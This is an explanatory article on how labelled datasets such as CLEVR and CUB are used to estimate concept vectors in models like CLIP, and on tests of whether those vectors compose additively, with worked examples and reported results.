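# Ground-truth concepts and tests of whether they compose in trained image and language models

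## What is a ground-truth concept, and where do the labels come from?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Examples include CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and large language models such as Llama. Given an input such as a photograph or a sentence, a foundation model computes a long list of numbers called an embedding. The list is a vector, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

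Nobody can tell by looking at an embedding that it came from a picture of a red ball. Research on concepts tries to connect the numbers to words. A concept, in this literature, is one human-named property, such as red or sphere. Concepts that exclude one another make up an attribute: red, green and blue belong to color, cube and sphere to shape. Pick one concept from each of several attributes and the result is a composite concept, such as red sphere. (Usage varies. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, use "concept" for what is here an attribute, and "value" for what is here a concept.)

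Suppose a vector v is meant to represent red. To measure how red an image is in the model's representation, *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work and takes the cosine similarity between v and the image's embedding z, which is z·v / (‖z‖‖v‖). The paper calls this the concept score. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is greater than 90°.

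A vector for red is much more useful if it combines with other vectors, so that adding it to the vector for sphere gives the vector for red sphere, or something close to it. Stein and colleagues give several reasons to want this. An analyst could explain a prediction by the concepts that went into it. An engineer could edit one part of a language model's behavior, such as its truthfulness, without changing the rest. Someone could build a classifier for a new task, such as identifying birds, from vectors for beak shapes, wing colors and surroundings. All of this is harder if red needs a different vector for spheres than for cubes.

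The number of composites also grows much faster than the number of concepts. With k attributes of n concepts each, there are k × n concepts but n^k composites. Ten attributes of ten concepts make 100 concepts and ten billion composites, and no training set has pictures of all ten billion. Uselis and colleagues give the example of a person on top of a cat, which is a less common photograph than a cat on top of a person. A model should match both images to the text "a photo of a person", although its training data may have contained only cats on people. A model that builds its embeddings from reusable parts has some chance of doing this.

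### Truth about the input and truth about the model

In machine learning, "ground truth" ordinarily means the right answer that a dataset records for each example. When applied to concepts inside a model, the phrase can refer to two different claims: "this image shows a red sphere", which is about the input, and "this model has a representation of red", which is about the model. A dataset label settles the first claim, apart from some labeling error, but doesn't settle the second.

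The usual way to compute a "ground-truth concept vector" is to average the embeddings of all images with a given label, such as "red". Stein and colleagues do this with CLIP because nobody supplies the model's true vectors, and they call the average a "surrogate" for the true representation. The name "ground-truth concept vector" is slightly unfortunate, because the ground truth is in the labels and the vector is an estimate of something that may not be in the model. An average exists for any grouping of images, even by the day of the week they were uploaded. For example, if a model received every image in grayscale, it would have no access to hue, but a researcher could still compute a "red" vector from the images labeled red.

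In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) describe concept extraction using a chain of functions. Hidden factors c (shape, pose, lighting) produce an image x = G(c), and the network f turns the image into activations, the model's internal numbers. Extracting concepts requires a function H that maps the activations back to the factors. Many different choices of H recover the factors about equally well, and without the true G and c nobody can tell which one is correct. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi therefore treat human concept labels as a partial reference for checking whether expected structure appears, but not as ground truth about the decomposition, because labels "reflect human choices, biases, and annotation limitations". Whether anyone can get closer than this to the truth about the model is an open dispute. Establishing the truth about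 the input seems easier, though it has its own problems, which depend a great deal on who or what made the labels.

### Rendered scenes

The cleanest labels come from programs that generate the images. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) describes a set of 100,000 images for testing whether systems can answer questions about images. A program first samples a scene graph, which is a list of three to ten objects, each with a shape, size, color, material and position. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the image from that list. There are three shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), two sizes, two materials and eight colors, which makes 96 kinds of object. Because the image is made from the labels, there are no annotator errors. Johnson and colleagues note that the scene graph could replace the vision part of a question-answering system with "perfect sight".

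Exact labels can still be open to dispute, as CLEVR's labels for spatial relations show. In ordinary English, whether one object is "behind" another depends on viewpoint and context as well as position, and CLEVR's designers found it hard to generate questions that matched this usage. They therefore defined an object as behind another if it lies farther along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground, which makes the labels correct by definition. A smaller problem of the same kind is that labels describe the scene, and the image may show little of what they describe. The program guarantees only that each object is at least partially visible, so the label "metal" can be exactly true of a cylinder that is mostly hidden behind a cube.

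Several other datasets work on the same principle. dSprites contains flat white shapes on a black background, with one image for every combination of shape, scale, rotation and position. In MPI3D, a robotic arm holds an object in front of a camera. Some of the images are real photographs, and for these the known settings are those of a physical machine in a laboratory. *PUG* (2023) is designed to look photorealistic. It imports 3D objects and backgrounds into Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, and compiles the result into a program. Researchers request images from this program with a short Python script and a configuration file.

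A generator can also produce every combination of color and shape equally often, which matters as much as the accuracy of its labels. In photographs, properties are correlated, so an average over all the red things in a photo collection partly reflects the other properties that red things tend to have.

### Photographs and the people who label them

CUB (in full, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Each photograph has 312 yes-or-no labels, which the dataset calls "attributes", for features such as a particular wing color or beak shape. Each photograph was judged by one worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely).

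*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) made CUB a standard test for concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, then uses only those predictions to produce its answer, here the species. The raw labels were too noisy because the workers were not bird experts and many of the attributes resemble each other. For the same species, one worker would mark the belly red and another would mark it rufous (reddish brown). Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if the workers marked more than 50 percent of the crows as having black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. They then dropped any attribute that, after the vote, held for fewer than 10 species, which cut the list from 312 to 112. They acknowledge that not every photograph fits its species' labels, since some hide the relevant part and since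 males, females and young birds of one species can look different.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species-level labels produced by the vote with the original per-image labels and found that they agree on about 82 percent of image–concept pairs. Hesitant annotators seem to account for little of the disagreement, since agreement rises only to about 84 percent among the answers with the highest certainty, which make up about 55 percent of the pairs.

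This figure does not measure how often two people agree, which nobody can compute from CUB's labels because only one worker labeled each photograph. It is also weaker than it seems. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent labels at about 1 to 9 for the average concept, so an annotator who marked everything absent would already match the species labels on most pairs.

In 64 to 65 percent of the conflicts, the worker marked the concept as present and the species label has it as absent. Some of these are minority plumages that the vote erased. Others are mistakes by the worker, and Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head for which somebody marked concepts for the body and the tail. In the remaining conflicts, the species label has the concept as present and the worker did not mark it, sometimes because that part of the bird, such as a long tail, is out of the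 frame. Agreement is lowest for concepts that are hard to see.

Voting therefore replaces one kind of error with another, which may be worse for concept vectors. Under species-level labels, all photographs of a species share one list of concepts, and no other species has the same list. A system that recognizes the species can infer the beak and tail concepts without using either part of the image, and it will score 100 percent on concepts. An average embedding has the same weakness. The average over all photographs of long-tailed species includes birds with no tail in view, along with anything else those species have in common. Saralajew and colleagues found a similar problem even in models restricted to small patches of the image. With species-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often responded to the head, the part that best identifies the species.

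The per-image labels avoid this but carry limited information. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the per-image labels alone, without the picture, the best one got 37.5 percent right. Reported accuracies for published concept bottleneck models are above 70 percent. This suggests that the 112 concepts omit much of what distinguishes one bird from another, although 37.5 percent is not a strict ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a yes-or-no label discards gradations of evidence in the image.

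A yes-or-no label also doesn't record how sure the annotator was. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) describes CUB-S, a new set of labels for which annotators spread probability over the options, up to 100 units for any single concept. A significant number of annotators consistently assigned too much probability in total, which added noise. Annotators also described what they saw using some of the attributes discarded in the cut from 312 to 112, so the filter may have removed information that matters to a human viewer.

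Expert labelers help, but they may not check every example. The other dataset in Koh and colleagues has 36,369 knee x-rays from an arthritis study. Two radiologists graded the overall severity in each x-ray, and a third reader helped resolve certain disagreements. Two readers also graded the narrowing of the joint space, but only one graded the remaining clinical concepts. Many patients were never assessed for those remaining concepts because their knees had not reached the threshold for arthritis, and the dataset records a zero for them. A zero can therefore mean either that a radiologist found nothing or that no radiologist looked.

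MIT-States also uses human labels, but its photographs show everyday things in various states, such as a sliced apple, rather than birds or knees. Its grid of objects and states has gaps because some combinations, such as a sliced river, don't exist.

### Statements filled in from a table

For language models, the counterpart of a rendered scene is a sentence generated from a template and a table of facts, such as a list of companies and the countries where they have their headquarters. Filling the template with the correct entry gives a true statement, and filling it with an entry from another row gives a false one. Each sentence also gets a second label from the topic of its table. Stein and colleagues use a dataset of this type with three topics (animals, companies and inventions), though their paper credits it to different earlier works in two places.

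The topic label is about as reliable as a label can be. The truth label depends on the table being accurate, and the table can go out of date when companies move. A sentence labeled false because its value came from the wrong row can also be true by accident. Even when the label correctly records that a sentence agrees with the table, a language model could respond to something correlated with that agreement, such as how often the two names occur near each other in text. The wording of the sentence doesn't separate these two properties. A color label on a rendered cube has less of this problem because redness is visible in the pixels.

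### Labels from another model

Human labels are expensive, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models to label the concepts in an image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared such labels with reference labels on three datasets. It measured precision, the share of the model's labels that match the reference, and recall, the share of the reference labels that the model also produced.

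On CUB, which has 112 concepts, most models reached at least 53 percent precision and 58 percent recall. LLaVa, a model that answers questions about images, had about 92 percent precision but only about 66 percent recall, so it was usually right when it marked a concept as present but missed about a third of the concepts that were there. G-DINO, which locates objects from a text description, exceeded 90 percent on both. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 39 concepts, LLaVa did best, with a little over 67 percent on each measure. On Shapes3D, whose 42 concepts describe simple solids in a colored room, CLIP did best, with just over 30 percent.

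The models did worst at labeling the simplest images, which are synthetic and come with perfect labels from the renderer. The proposed explanation is that the models learned from captions that mention hair color and eyeglasses but presumably not the floor color of a synthetic room. The comparison did not test this hypothesis. It also left out the larger models of the time, which were too expensive to use for labeling whole datasets, and newer models may do much better.

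The high scores on CUB are also somewhat suspect. If the reference labels are the species-level ones, as the number 112 suggests, a labeler who reported only what each photograph shows would agree with them on about 82 percent of pairs. Scoring well above that requires some knowledge of what the species usually looks like. In that case, G-DINO's 90 percent could reflect the same shortcut that Saralajew and colleagues describe, rather than a better ability to recognize what each photograph shows.

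Labels may also not be independent of the model being studied. Suppose a researcher uses CLIP to label which images are red, then averages CLIP's embeddings of those images. Where CLIP confuses red with orange, the labels repeat the error, and the average looks cleaner than it should. Some concept bottleneck models skip image labeling altogether. As Rocchi and colleagues describe them, a language model such as GPT-3 generates the list of concepts and CLIP turns each phrase directly into a vector, so no one checks any image against any concept.

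Models can also generate names for concepts that have no labels. Stein and colleagues used a method to find candidate concept vectors without labels. For each vector, they showed GPT-4o the 20 highest-scoring images and asked it to caption each one, then name what they shared. The names included "Birds with food in their beaks" and the less helpful "Tools and Objects in Close-Up". Such a name fits the 20 images used to produce it but may not fit the next 200.

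### Who chose the attributes?

Even when every label is correct, someone has chosen the set of possible labels. CLEVR has eight colors, CUB has fifteen for the belly alone, and the bird subset in Stein and colleagues has only brown, white and black. CUB lists rufous as a separate color, but annotators with a shorter list would have to label a rufous belly brown or red. If they label rufous birds red, the average embedding for red changes even though the model is the same.

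"Large" is harder because it depends on the comparison. In CLEVR, where objects come in two absolute sizes, the word has a fixed meaning. Photographs of birds have no such convention. A large wren is still a small bird, and a wren in close-up can fill the frame as much as an albatross farther away. An annotator who marks a bird as large has probably recognized the species first, so the size label already contains some information about species.

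To say that concepts combine, researchers usually assume that every input has exactly one concept from each attribute, so each input belongs to one cell of a k-dimensional grid, where k is the number of attributes. Uselis and colleagues defend this as a reasonable description of a large part of the world, but they acknowledge its limits. A cell cannot record which property belongs to which object or how objects are arranged in space, and variation outside the chosen attributes counts as nuisance. A CLEVR scene with a red cube and a blue sphere doesn't fit the grid because its color is both red and blue, so tests of composition tend to use a small subset with one object per image. A bird with black and white wings doesn't fit either, unless somebody adds a value such as "multi-colored" (CUB has one for patterns on the back), and that value is not a color in the sense that black is.

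Stein and colleagues point out that, in language, combining "hot" and "dog" does not give the meaning of "hot dog", and a flat list of concepts cannot distinguish a "(small blue) car" from a "small (blue car)".

Some concepts have no label because nobody thought of them. Their unsupervised method found a concept in CLIP's embeddings of the CUB photographs that they named "Birds in Hands", and the highest-scoring images do show birds in people's hands. It also combined sensibly with another concept to give white birds in hands. CUB has no label for it, so a test that starts from CUB's labels could not have found this concept in CLIP, and its results would not have shown that anything was missing.

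## How are labeled concepts turned into vectors, and when do the vectors compose?

In practice, computing the average embedding that stands for red takes three steps:

1. Run every image through the model and store its embedding.
2. Center the embeddings: work out the average embedding of the whole dataset and subtract it from each one.
3. Average the centered embeddings of all the images labeled red.

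Stein and colleagues explain the steps in this order on the website DebugML, though subtracting the overall average at the end would produce the same vector. Composite concepts get their vectors in the same way, from images that have both labels. Stein and colleagues use CLEVR images with three colors and three shapes, which gives three color vectors, three shape vectors and nine vectors for color-shape pairs, or 15 in total.

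Centering removes whatever all the embeddings have in common. Suppose every embedding has a third coordinate of 10, whatever the image shows. Red adds 1 to the first coordinate and blue subtracts 1, while cube and sphere do the same to the second. With equal numbers of each combination, the uncentered averages for red and cube are (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). Their cosine similarity is about 0.99, although color and shape affect different coordinates. After centering, the averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the cosine is 0. (Centering also has side effects that have nothing to do with the model. With only two equally common colors, for example, it always makes their vectors exact opposites.)

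The direction of a centered vector depends on the other images in the dataset. If a share p of the images is red, the centered vector for red equals (1 − p) times the difference between the average red embedding and the average non-red embedding, so it points from "not red" to "red". In a dataset of red and orange objects, it points from orange to red.

### Classifiers, differences of means and prompts

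Many researchers train a classifier instead of taking an average. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label from embeddings, and its weights form a vector that can represent the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the best-known version, the concept activation vector. To get a vector for "striped", an analyst collects photos of striped objects and random photos, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

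A third option, the difference of means, subtracts the average embedding of examples without the concept from the average embedding of examples with it. By the algebra above, it has the same direction as the centered average. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes a method, FastCAV, that also gives this direction, since its vector runs from the overall mean to the mean of the concept's examples.

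Averaging image embeddings to find a concept's vector assumes that everything other than the concept cancels out across the images. Using a classifier's weight vector assumes that the best direction for telling red from non-red is also the direction in which red moves an embedding, which need not be true. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-dimensional counterexample in which the concept changes only the first coordinate, but unrelated noise changes both together. The second coordinate carries no information about the concept by itself, but it does indicate how much of the first is noise. A good classifier therefore uses the second coordinate to cancel the noise in the first, which tilts its weight vector away from the concept's direction. If the noise runs at 45° and there is little other noise, the tilt approaches 45°. The difference of means stays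 on the first axis, because the noise has the same average with and without the concept.

Scale also causes problems. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 makes the concept's effect on it 1,000 times larger, but logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) compensates by making the weight on that coordinate 1,000 times smaller.

To compare the methods in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts they could add to or remove from an image. They stamped a date onto photos of skin lesions, brightened x-rays of hands, and swapped one body part of computer-generated birds. They passed each image through the network with and without the concept, and treated the difference between the two embeddings as the true direction for that image. They measured the cosine between each method's vector and these differences, averaged over images. The difference of means was closer to the true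 direction than the weights of a support vector machine, the usual classifier for this purpose, in every convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG16 and on all three datasets. But the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

This comparison somewhat favors the difference of means, because the "true direction" is also a difference between embeddings, and averaging it over image pairs gives a difference of means. A practical task provides better evidence. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that relied on the stamped date as a shortcut for diagnosing melanoma, then retrained them with a penalty on sensitivity along the estimated vector. On test images that all carried the date, the correction raised VGG16's accuracy from 28 percent to at most 37 percent with a classifier's vector, and to 69 percent with the difference of means.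 But for ResNet18 on the brightened x-rays, logistic regression did better than the difference of means, with 74 percent against 67. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers for detecting a concept and differences of means for finding its direction, which is what tests of composition need.

Classifier vectors are also less stable than averages, which vary with the sample but not with training. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that classifier vectors depend on which random examples the analyst draws and on randomness in training. *α-TCAV* (2026) accordingly treats the vector as a random quantity with its own variance. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), two common training algorithms, SGD and Adam, produced weights with visibly different distributions for the same concepts.

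Every method depends on which images are chosen as examples without the concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found in a skin-cancer application that a different set of these negative examples could substantially change what a vector meant. They also warn that a vector with one label can contain several concepts. They call a vector for "striped" entangled with red if images of red things score higher along it than images without red. A vector can also encode position, such as stripes on the right of the picture. Each vector is found in one layer, and Nicolson and colleagues give evidence that vectors for the same concept in two layers do not have equivalent effects on the network.

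*Probing the Probes* lists similarities between classifier vectors that look like entanglement. The cosine is 0.535 between "countertop" and "toilet" and −0.374 between "sky" and "toilet". Presumably the classifiers learned to detect indoor scenes along with the objects. But the network could also represent countertops and toilets similarly, and the cosine alone can't distinguish these explanations.

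CLIP can provide a concept vector without labeled images, by embedding a prompt such as "a photo of a red object". This assumes that "red" contributes the same thing to the prompt's embedding as to those of longer captions, and that the filler word "object" contributes nothing in particular. Using the vector on images also requires text and image embeddings to be comparable. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, note that CLIP's text and image embeddings are not well aligned. They suggest that differences between embeddings are safer to use, since the difference between two captions can match the difference between two images even if captions and images occupy different regions of the embedding space.

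### When color and shape are correlated

Averaging the embeddings that share a label can give badly wrong concept vectors when labels are correlated in the data, even if the model's own concept vectors compose perfectly. Suppose a model represents red as (1, 0), blue as (−1, 0), cube as (0, 1) and sphere as (0, −1), and embeds each object as the sum of its color and shape vectors, so that a red cube is at (1, 1). The dataset has equal numbers of red and blue objects, but 90 percent of the red ones are cubes and 90 percent of the blue ones are spheres.

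The average red embedding has a first coordinate of 1 and a second coordinate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the estimated vector for red is (1, 0.8). By the same calculation, the estimated vector for cube is (0.8, 1). The cosine between them is 1.6/1.64, or about 0.98, which puts the estimates only 13° apart even though the true directions are at right angles.

Averaging in two stages solves the problem. The first stage computes a mean for each of the four cells (red cubes, red spheres, blue cubes, blue spheres), and the second averages the means of the cells that share a label, with equal weight. Red becomes the midpoint of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which is (1, 0), and cube becomes (0, 1). Centering makes no difference here, because the average of the whole dataset is already (0, 0). More data doesn't help either, because a larger sample with the same proportions gives the same answer more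 precisely.

In this example, a classifier does better than a plain average, the reverse of what Pahde and colleagues found. Without noise, the first coordinate identifies color perfectly, and a least-squares classifier uses only that coordinate. With noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, shape provides extra evidence about color, and the classifier's vector is about 30° from the true direction, compared with 39° for the plain average. The proof that favors the difference of means assumes that everything else in the embedding is unrelated to the label, but here shape is related to it.

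Equal weighting gives noisy means as much influence as precise ones. If 50 red images show spheres and 450 show cubes, the mean for red spheres has about three times the sampling error of the mean for red cubes. If no images show a particular combination of color and shape, that combination has no mean, and filling the gap by assuming that color and shape add up would presuppose the property being tested. Equal weighting also balances only the labeled attributes. If most red objects in the photos are also shiny and nobody recorded the material, the vector for red will partly represent shininess.

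### Three definitions of composing

Researchers have used several definitions of what it means for the vectors for red and sphere to combine into the vector for red sphere, and a model can satisfy some of these definitions but not others.

The least demanding definition of composition uses concept scores, the cosine similarities between an image's embedding and each concept vector. It requires an image's score for red sphere to be a positively weighted sum of its scores for red and for sphere. In practice, Stein and colleagues test this by fitting a linear model that predicts from the two scores whether the image shows a red sphere. Any part of a concept vector that is perpendicular to all of the dataset's embeddings affects the scores only through the vector's length, so two quite different vectors can rank the images identically.

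A stronger definition, also from Stein and colleagues, applies to the vectors themselves and requires R(red sphere) = a·R(red) + b·R(sphere), where R(c) is the vector for concept c, and a and b are positive. The rule for scores follows from this one, once the weights are adjusted for the lengths of the vectors. Requiring positive weights excludes cases in which red sphere equals sphere minus red. But a and b may differ for every composite, so the definition would still allow the weight on red to be five times the weight on shape for red spheres and a fifth of it for red cubes.

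Trager and colleagues use a stricter definition, which applies to a whole grid of composites at once and requires every concept to contribute the same vector wherever it appears. For two attributes, this means u(red, sphere) = u(red) + u(sphere), u(red, cube) = u(red) + u(cube), and so on for every cell, with no adjustable weights. They call such a set of vectors "decomposable"; another name for the property is additive structure.

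Composite vectors have additive structure exactly when the difference between two of them does not depend on the concepts they share. For example, the step from blue cube to red cube must equal the step from blue sphere to red sphere, so the four vectors form a parallelogram. A researcher can check this without estimating a vector for red, by computing red cube − blue cube − red sphere + blue sphere and measuring how far the result is from zero.

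Additive structure also limits how many dimensions the composites can span. If the attributes have n₁, n₂, …, n_k concepts, the limit is 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1). The 1 is for a shared constant, and each attribute adds one dimension fewer than it has concepts because only the differences between its concepts matter. The nine combinations of three colors and three shapes therefore span at most five dimensions, and the ten billion combinations of ten attributes with ten concepts each span at most 91. Trager and colleagues point out that vectors chosen without special structure would exceed the limit. But staying within the limit doesn't prove additive structure. If the nine color-shape vectors were scattered irregularly along one line, they would satisfy it, but changing the color would not shift the vector by the same amount for every shape.

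### Why single-concept vectors need centering

Even a perfectly additive grid does not determine the vectors for single concepts. Adding any vector t to every color vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged, so the new vectors for red and sphere fit the composites exactly as well as the old ones. Depending on t, the vectors for red and sphere can be perpendicular, parallel or opposed. Trager and colleagues conclude that an uncentered vector of this kind has no meaning by itself.

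They show that centering removes the ambiguity. The grid gets a constant u₀, and the vectors within each attribute have to sum to zero:

u(red, sphere) = u₀ + u(red) + u(sphere)

Averaging both sides over all cells leaves only u₀, and averaging over the red cells leaves u₀ + u(red), so the solution is unique. The vector for red now represents how red differs from the average of the listed colors. Adding orange to the list changes the vector for red, even if the model and the images of red things stay the same.

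Real embeddings are never exactly additive, so Trager and colleagues also derive the closest additive approximation, the one with the smallest total squared distance from the embeddings. It can be computed directly from averages. The constant u₀ is the average of all cells, and the vector for red is the average of the red cells minus u₀. This is the two-stage average that repaired the confounded example. Trager and colleagues call the resulting vectors "ideal words" because they function as words but are not the embedding of any actual word. Subtracting u₀ and a composite's ideal words from its embedding leaves the interaction, which no sum of single-concept vectors can account for.

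The cells may also have unequal weights, for example to reduce the influence of a phrase with its own meaning, such as "green house", but each cell's weight must be the product of a color weight and a shape weight. In the confounded dataset, the cells' shares (45, 5, 5 and 45 percent) are not such products, which is why averaging every image equally gave the wrong vectors.

### Learning the parts

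The formula for ideal words applies to sums, squared distances and complete grids. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) offers a more general method, tree reconstruction error. The researcher supplies a breakdown of each input into parts, a rule for combining vectors and a measure of distance. An optimizer searches for the vectors, one per part, whose combinations come closest to the model's representations. The remaining error is the score, which is zero if the representations follow the rule exactly. With addition, squared distance and one representation for each cell of a full grid, the search would find the same approximation as ideal words.

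The researcher has to restrict the rule for combining vectors in advance. If every input has a different breakdown and the rule can be any function, some rule always brings the error to zero, because it can list the right output for each combination. Whether a representation is compositional therefore depends on the rule chosen. Andreas mostly uses addition, but addition gives the same result for a green square with a blue triangle as for a green triangle with a blue square. For scenes with two objects, Andreas transforms the two vectors with different matrices before adding them.

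Andreas checked the method against human judgment, using embeddings of two-word English phrases. Phrases tended to have lower errors when people rated their meaning as following from the words, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest. In another experiment, a small network learned to recognize visual concepts from example images. The error rose and later fell during training, and it correlated with how much information the representations kept about their inputs (0.70).

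A third experiment shows why a low error can mislead. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects in a made-up code and a listener tries to reconstruct them. One third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. Codes with a lower error had a smaller drop in performance on these new object pairs (correlation 0.50), which seems to support the idea that composition helps generalization. But codes with a lower error also performed worse overall (correlation 0.57), largely because many of them were trivial. For example, a code that uses the same message for everything is perfectly compositional but tells the listener nothing about the objects. Additive structure has the same weakness, since a model that gives every image the same embedding satisfies it exactly.

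Raw errors are also hard to compare between models, because some representations are easier to approximate than others. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the error for the real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. A ratio well below 1 means the real attributes account for structure in the representations that random ones don't.

When an optimizer learns the vectors for the parts, the model may not use those vectors anywhere else. For example, the learned vector for "polo" may work well in "polo shirt" but be nothing like the model's embedding of "polo" alone. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies a stricter test to language models, taking the vectors for the parts from the model itself and fitting only the rule that combines them.

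### Separability and disentanglement

Additive structure and linear separability are different properties, and neither implies the other. A concept is linearly separable if a linear classifier can predict it from the embeddings. If red cubes are at (1, 1), red spheres at (1, −1), blue cubes at (−1, 3) and blue spheres at (−1, −1), the first coordinate gives the color and the sign of the second gives the shape, so both concepts are perfectly separable. But the step from blue to red is (2, −2) for cubes and (2, 0) for spheres, so the grid is not additive.

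Concept vectors can add exactly even when a classifier cannot distinguish some of the combinations. If a one-dimensional model represents red and cube as +1 and blue and sphere as −1, then red cube is at 2, blue sphere is at −2, and red sphere and blue cube are both at 0, so no classifier can tell those two apart. High accuracy from a linear probe is also not evidence that concepts compose. Stein and colleagues give an example in which each concept vector perfectly identifies the images that have the concept, yet adding the vectors for red and blue gives the vector for red sphere.

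Disentanglement is harder to compare because researchers use the word for several properties. Often it means that each attribute has its own coordinates, or at least directions perpendicular to those of the other attributes. Additive structure requires neither. If red is (1, 0) and cube is (1, 0.1), with blue and sphere as their negatives, the grid is additive even though the color and shape directions are nearly parallel. Trager and colleagues relate additive structure to a definition based on symmetry, in which a linear transformation can swap red with blue while leaving shape unchanged. They prove that additive vectors satisfy this definition if they span as many dimensions as the limit allows. The one-dimensional example does not satisfy the definition because color and shape together need two dimensions (three if there is a nonzero constant) and have only one.

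### What additive structure means for CLIP

Trager and colleagues also explain that additive structure would make color and shape conditionally independent in CLIP's predictions. Given the image, knowing the color would not change the predicted probability of each shape. CLIP compares an image embedding v with a caption embedding u by taking their dot product u·v, and it assigns the caption a probability proportional to exp(u·v). If u is the sum of a color vector and a shape vector, then u·v is the sum of a color term and a shape term. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so the probability of "red sphere" given the image is the probability of red times the probability of sphere.

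Conversely, if the factors are conditionally independent given every image, and the image embeddings span the whole space, the caption embeddings must be additive. So additivity and conditional independence are equivalent for CLIP.

Conditional independence limits what a model can express. For example, a blurry photo might show either a red apple or a green pear, with even odds. A model with additive captions can't express this. If it gives red and green equal probability, and does the same for apple and pear, it must give a red pear the same 25 percent as a red apple. The restriction matters less for a clear photo, which leaves little doubt about the color or the fruit.

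Strict independence seems unlikely to hold everywhere, so Trager and colleagues consider weaker conditions. If the most likely object for a given image is the same whichever adjective you assume, and the most likely adjective is the same whichever object you assume, then replacing the caption embeddings with their additive approximations leaves CLIP's top choice for that image unchanged. This can be true even if the embeddings are far from additive. But if the full ranking of the options is equally stable for images in every direction of the space, the embeddings must be additive.

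### Classifying images with ideal words

Trager and colleagues tested ideal words by using CLIP to label photographs with an adjective and an object, without any training on the datasets. MIT-States has 115 adjectives and 245 objects, for 28,175 possible pairs. UT Zappos has 16 fine-grained states and 12 types of shoe, for 192 possible pairs. The standard method embeds a caption for every pair ("an image of a sliced apple") and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photo's. Trager and colleagues compared this method with ideal words computed from those captions, and with prompts that name only the adjective or only the object.

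| Dataset | Method | Pair correct | Adjective correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Full pair captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | Single-word prompts | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | Full pair captions | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT Zappos | Single-word prompts | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT Zappos | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

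On MIT-States, ideal words scored higher than the full captions while using only 360 vectors (115 for adjectives and 245 for nouns) instead of 28,175. On UT Zappos, they scored higher on adjectives but lower on pairs (10.8 percent versus 12.4). They scored higher than single-word prompts on every measure, so an average over many captions seems to represent an adjective's contribution better than a prompt with the adjective alone.

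Using fewer vectors saves work only when classifying images, because computing the ideal words in this test required first embedding all 28,175 captions. Still, the result shows that sums of single-concept vectors keep most of what CLIP's caption embeddings contribute to this task, and sometimes improve on it.

This result is weaker evidence that the caption embeddings are additive. If they were exactly additive, sums of ideal words would reproduce them perfectly, and the two methods would make the same choice for every photo. The improvement on MIT-States and the loss on UT Zappos are therefore both signs of interaction. The improvement suggests that some of what the sums leave out was unhelpful for classification. One possible reason is that most of the 28,175 pairs never occur in the test photos and many make no sense, so choosing their captions is always wrong. Averaging may smooth out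 the peculiarities of those captions' embeddings. Trager and colleagues did not test this explanation. Both methods also get the pair wrong at least 87 percent of the time.

The vectors in this test also come from text. The photographs are only the items being classified, so the result doesn't show that CLIP's image embeddings are additive.

### Other uses, and an untrained model

Ideal words also helped when a label was correlated with something irrelevant. In the Waterbirds dataset, CLIP has to tell land birds from water birds, but the background can mislead it. Trager and colleagues averaged the caption vectors for each kind of bird over several backgrounds, which raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.3 to 64.6 percent. A more elaborate method reached 68.8 percent. On a similar task with hair color and gender in CelebA, averaging reached 83.9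 percent on the worst-performing group, compared with 76.1 percent for the more elaborate method.

A shopping task shows how much centering can matter. The goal was to find a photo of a particular garment from a description such as "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch", given five photos of the shirt. Trager and colleagues embedded the description with the generic word "shirt", added the average embedding of the five photos, and subtracted the average embedding of shirts in general. This scored 37.0 on a scale where 100 means the right photo always comes first, but only 22.1 without the subtraction. PALAVRA, a method that trains a new word for each garment, scored 28.4.

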